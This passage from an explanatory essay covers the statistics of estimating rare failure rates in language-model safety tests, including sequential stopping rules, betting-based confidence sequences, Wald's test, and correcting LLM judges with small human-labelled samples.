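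Pooling the prompts gives a tighter limit on the average failure rate. If all 90 prompts produced 50 clean answers each, the average would be at most about one in 1,500, but a single prompt could still fail 6% of the time.

### Intervals with no width

Another rule is to stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. The textbook interval for a failure rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

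where p̂ is the share of failures in n samples. If there are no failures, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval. A tester who waits for a narrow interval would therefore stop at the first check, even after five samples.

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) avoids this by using the Wilson interval, which runs from zero to 3.84 / (n + 3.84) when there are no failures in n samples. One of its examples targets a width of ten percentage points, which takes 35 samples without a failure. A width of one point takes 381, and a tenth of a point takes about 3,800. A target that suits a test of coding ability can therefore be far too loose for a safety test.

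Ortin's procedure recalculates the interval after every run, which creates a different problem.

### Why repeated looks inflate the error

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary 95% interval may no longer contain the true value 95% of the time when the results determine when to stop. Each look at the results is another chance to be misled, and the tester stops at the first look that gives the desired answer.

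Suppose a model must fail less than 1% of the time. A test of fixed size can show this with 299 samples and no failures, 473 samples and one failure, or 628 samples and two. A tester might start with 299 and extend the test to the next size whenever a failure prevents a pass. With two extensions allowed, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 9.3% chance of passing, nearly double the intended 5%.

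One correction treats the test as a series of bets. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use this approach to decide whether an updated model has become better, become worse or stayed within a tolerance. For a simple failure rate, it works as follows:

1. The tester starts with an imaginary $1.
2. Before each sample, the tester bets part of the money that the sample will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%.
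3. The model passes if the money reaches $20.

If the true rate is 1% or more, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results. A tester who stakes half the money each time gains about 0.5% on a clean sample and loses half on a failure. Passing then takes 595 clean samples if there are no failures, and about 138 more for each failure. A tester who stakes everything needs only 299 clean samples, as in the fixed test, but can't continue after a single failure because all the money is gone.

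A tester builds an always-valid interval, also called a confidence sequence, by running a test like this against every possible failure rate and keeping the rates the test has not ruled out. The tester can look at the interval after every sample and stop at any point. *CELEUS* (2026) combines these intervals with a careful choice of test questions and reports reaching a target interval width with 54% to 62% fewer samples than other methods.

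That saving applies to ordinary scores. *CELEUS* draws its questions from a fixed pool and adds a margin of error because the pool is only a sample of possible questions. With a pool of 10,000 questions and half of a 5% error allowance set aside for this, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Testing more of the pool doesn't reduce this margin, so with a pool of that size the method can't show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000.

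The type of interval also matters. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a simple always-valid interval to decide when to stop asking a model whether a message is safe. For a single failure rate, the margin on either side of the estimate would be

√[ln(4n² / δ) / (2n)]

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 5%, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 140,000 clean samples, because the margin is just as wide when failures are rare as when they are common. The betting test with half stakes needs 595.

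### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing for quality control, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recounts. His test compares two specific claims. Suppose a developer wants to accept a model that fails 0.1% of the time and reject one that fails 1% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each case. After every sample, the tester calculates how much more likely the results are under the lower rate:

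R = (0.999 / 0.99)^(clean samples) × (0.001 / 0.01)^(failures)

The model passes when R reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and fails when R drops to 1/19. A clean sample raises R by about 0.9%, while a failure divides it by ten.

A run with no failures passes after 326 samples, because 326 × ln(0.999 / 0.99) is just over ln 19. A run with one failure passes after 581 samples. A second failure within the first 185 samples ends the test immediately.

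The fixed test of 299 clean samples is shorter, but it only rules out the 1% failure rate. It would reject about a quarter of models that fail 0.1% of the time. A fixed test that keeps both errors to about 5% takes 628 samples and allows up to two failures. The table shows how Wald's test would perform at different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Average samples | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
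| 0 | 326 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 410 | 98% |
| 0.3% | about 540 | 73% |
| 1% | about 250 | 5% |
| 5% | about 40 | almost none |

Early stopping saves the most samples when the model is bad. Testing a model that fails 5% of the time takes about 40 samples instead of 628, while testing one that fails 0.1% of the time takes about 410. Some of the saving on bad models doesn't require special statistics, because a tester running the fixed 628-sample test can also stop at the third failure, when the model can no longer pass.

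Lower targets don't change this pattern. If the two rates are one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, a run with no failures takes about 32,700 samples, slightly more than the 30,000 a fixed test needs to rule out the higher rate. Sequential testing therefore helps a developer reject weak candidates, but does little to reduce the number of samples needed to show that the final one is safe.

Stopping early also makes the order of the prompts matter. If a test suite begins with 400 easy prompts, a model could pass before reaching the difficult ones. The tester should draw prompts at random from the whole suite and still run every critical question. The share of failures at the stopping point is a poor estimate of the true failure rate. If a test ends after two failures in the first ten samples, the observed rate is 20%, even if the true rate is 2%.

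### What judging costs and how judges err

Judging 10,000 answers at a minute each would take a person 167 hours and cost about $16,700 at $100 an hour. Broadwater estimates that generating and judging 11,250 answers with models costs $0.95 in total. For chat answers, human judging can therefore cost far more than everything else in the test.

How well model judges agree with people depends on the task. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with people on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and the model chose the same answer 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects taste, since people's own preferences are noisy. Zhou and colleagues combined two models to judge factual answers against reference answers, and the combination agreed with people on 95% of 24,785 answers.

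Even 95% agreement is too low to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000, because the errors would greatly outnumber the failures. Broadwater checked 100 of 72,620 model judgments by hand. If all 100 had been correct, up to 3% of the judgments, or about 2,200, could still have been wrong.

The definition of a failure can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In Broadwater's results, Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers count as failures. The ratio rises to 11.4 when answers that avoid an explicit refusal also count, and falls to 2.5 when gibberish counts too. People can correct a judge only if they apply the same definition.

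Asking the same judge again reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Karnam and Joshi questioned the judge repeatedly, and on one of their two datasets this cut the share of safe messages that the system wrongly flagged from 15.9% to 9.5%. The share of dangerous messages that it missed stayed about the same.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic trade-off. Using only the judge's labels gives a biased estimate, and using only a small set of human labels gives a noisy one. Prediction-powered inference combines them with the same kind of correction that Zhang and colleagues applied to predicted test scores. A model judges every answer, people judge a random part, and the average difference between them corrects the model's result:

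estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (person's label − judge's label) over the checked answers

Suppose a judge model marks 12% of 10,000 answers as unnecessary refusals. People then check a random 500 of those answers and mark 50 as unnecessary refusals, while the judge marked 65. The judge's rate in this sample is 3 percentage points higher than theirs, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 9%. If people and the judge disagreed on 25 of the 500, the margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to check more than 800 answers to get the same margin.

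Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this kind of correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, a randomly chosen human sample can at best do the work of one that is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as large, no matter how many answers the judge labels. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, this factor is at most two. In their main experiments, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

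Zhou and colleagues report a larger reduction in human labels. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge updates to several older Llama and Mistral models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Prediction-powered inference needed roughly a quarter as many labels as the same test without a judge. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because the judge was much stronger than the models it judged. A company testing its best model may have no stronger judge, although recognising a harmful answer can be easier than writing one.

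Rare failures reduce the saving further. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 answers, and the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The judge agrees with people on 99% of answers, but the squared correlation between its labels and theirs (ρ²) is only about 0.06, because most of its flags are false alarms. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by at most about 6%.

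The basic formula would do worse here than human labels alone. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge is worth using in the basic formula only if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the human labels. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the judge would have to disagree with people on fewer than one answer in 1,000, but this judge disagrees on about ten in 1,000. The 6% saving requires a tuned version of the formula, described in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which adjusts how much weight the judge gets.

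### Failures that the judge doesn't flag

A judge is more useful for rare failures if people read everything it flags. Suppose it flags 100 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm 60 of those as failures. They also read a random 300 of the 9,900 unflagged answers and find no failures.

By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged answers, or 99 answers, could be failures. The total could therefore be anywhere from 60 to 159, a failure rate of 0.6% to about 1.6%. Reporting only 0.6% would leave out these possible misses. The usual error formula would also leave them out, because a sample with no misses has no variation, so the calculated uncertainty about misses is zero, as with the textbook interval.

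Lowering the limit from 99 to 10 would take about 2,400 human checks of unflagged answers. At a minute each, the checks would take 40 hours and cost $4,000, compared with $100 to generate the test's answers.

A cheaper approach is to measure what share of known failures the judge catches, using examples from red-teaming or user reports. If it catches 80%, the 60 confirmed failures suggest a total of about 75, including 15 that it missed. This assumes that the missed failures resemble the known ones. If the judge always misses harmful advice written as a story, and the known examples contain no stories, the estimate excludes all failures of that kind.

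### Choosing which answers people check

People can learn more from each label if they don't choose answers purely at random. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the answers into groups, such as flagged, doubtful and apparently safe, and samples each group separately. With W as a group's share of all answers,

estimate = Σ W × (share of failures among the answers checked in that group)

The tester can then check most of the doubtful answers without exaggerating the overall failure rate. Grouping answers by subject also ensures that people read enough about, say, medicine. But if 9,400 of the 9,900 unflagged answers look safe, and people read all 500 doubtful answers but only 300 of the safe-looking ones, up to 94 of the safe-looking answers could still be failures.

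In active labelling, each answer has its own chance of a human check, usually higher where the judge is more likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for the unequal chances by calculating a value for each answer:

value = judge's label + (person's label − judge's label) / π

where π is the chance that a person checks that answer. The second term is zero if nobody checks it. The average of these values is the estimate. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the model that guides the choice can be smaller than the model under test, so choosing the answers need not be expensive.

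The correction works only if every answer has a known, nonzero chance of being checked by a person. If people never check the answers that the judge model rates safe with high confidence, they can't find the failures among those answers by labeling more of the others.

A very small chance satisfies this condition but causes the same problem as the rarely sampled stories in the importance-sampling example. If the judge confidently misses ten failures and each has a 1% chance of a human check, then about 90% of the time people check none of them and the estimate of missed failures is zero.

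Zhou and colleagues found that concentrating human checks on doubtful answers can require more labels than checking at random without a judge. A common rule, Neyman allocation, chooses answers in proportion to the judge's uncertainty. On MMLU-Pro, it needed 9.5 times as many human labels as Zhou and colleagues' method, while random checks without a judge needed 5.4 times as many. In one simulation, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate.

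More accurate judges made Neyman allocation less efficient because it assigned few human checks to answers they scored with high confidence. When an answer has little chance of being checked, an unexpected label on it gets a very large weight and could wipe out the tester's imaginary money. The tester therefore has to keep every bet small, which delays a decision even if no unexpected label appears. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by giving each answer a minimum chance of being checked, in proportion to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

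Giving each of the 9,900 unflagged answers at least a 3% chance of being checked means about 300 checks, and the limit on missed failures stays at roughly 99, as before. Checking more of the doubtful answers may find more failures, but it does not lower the limit for the answers that the judge confidently called safe.
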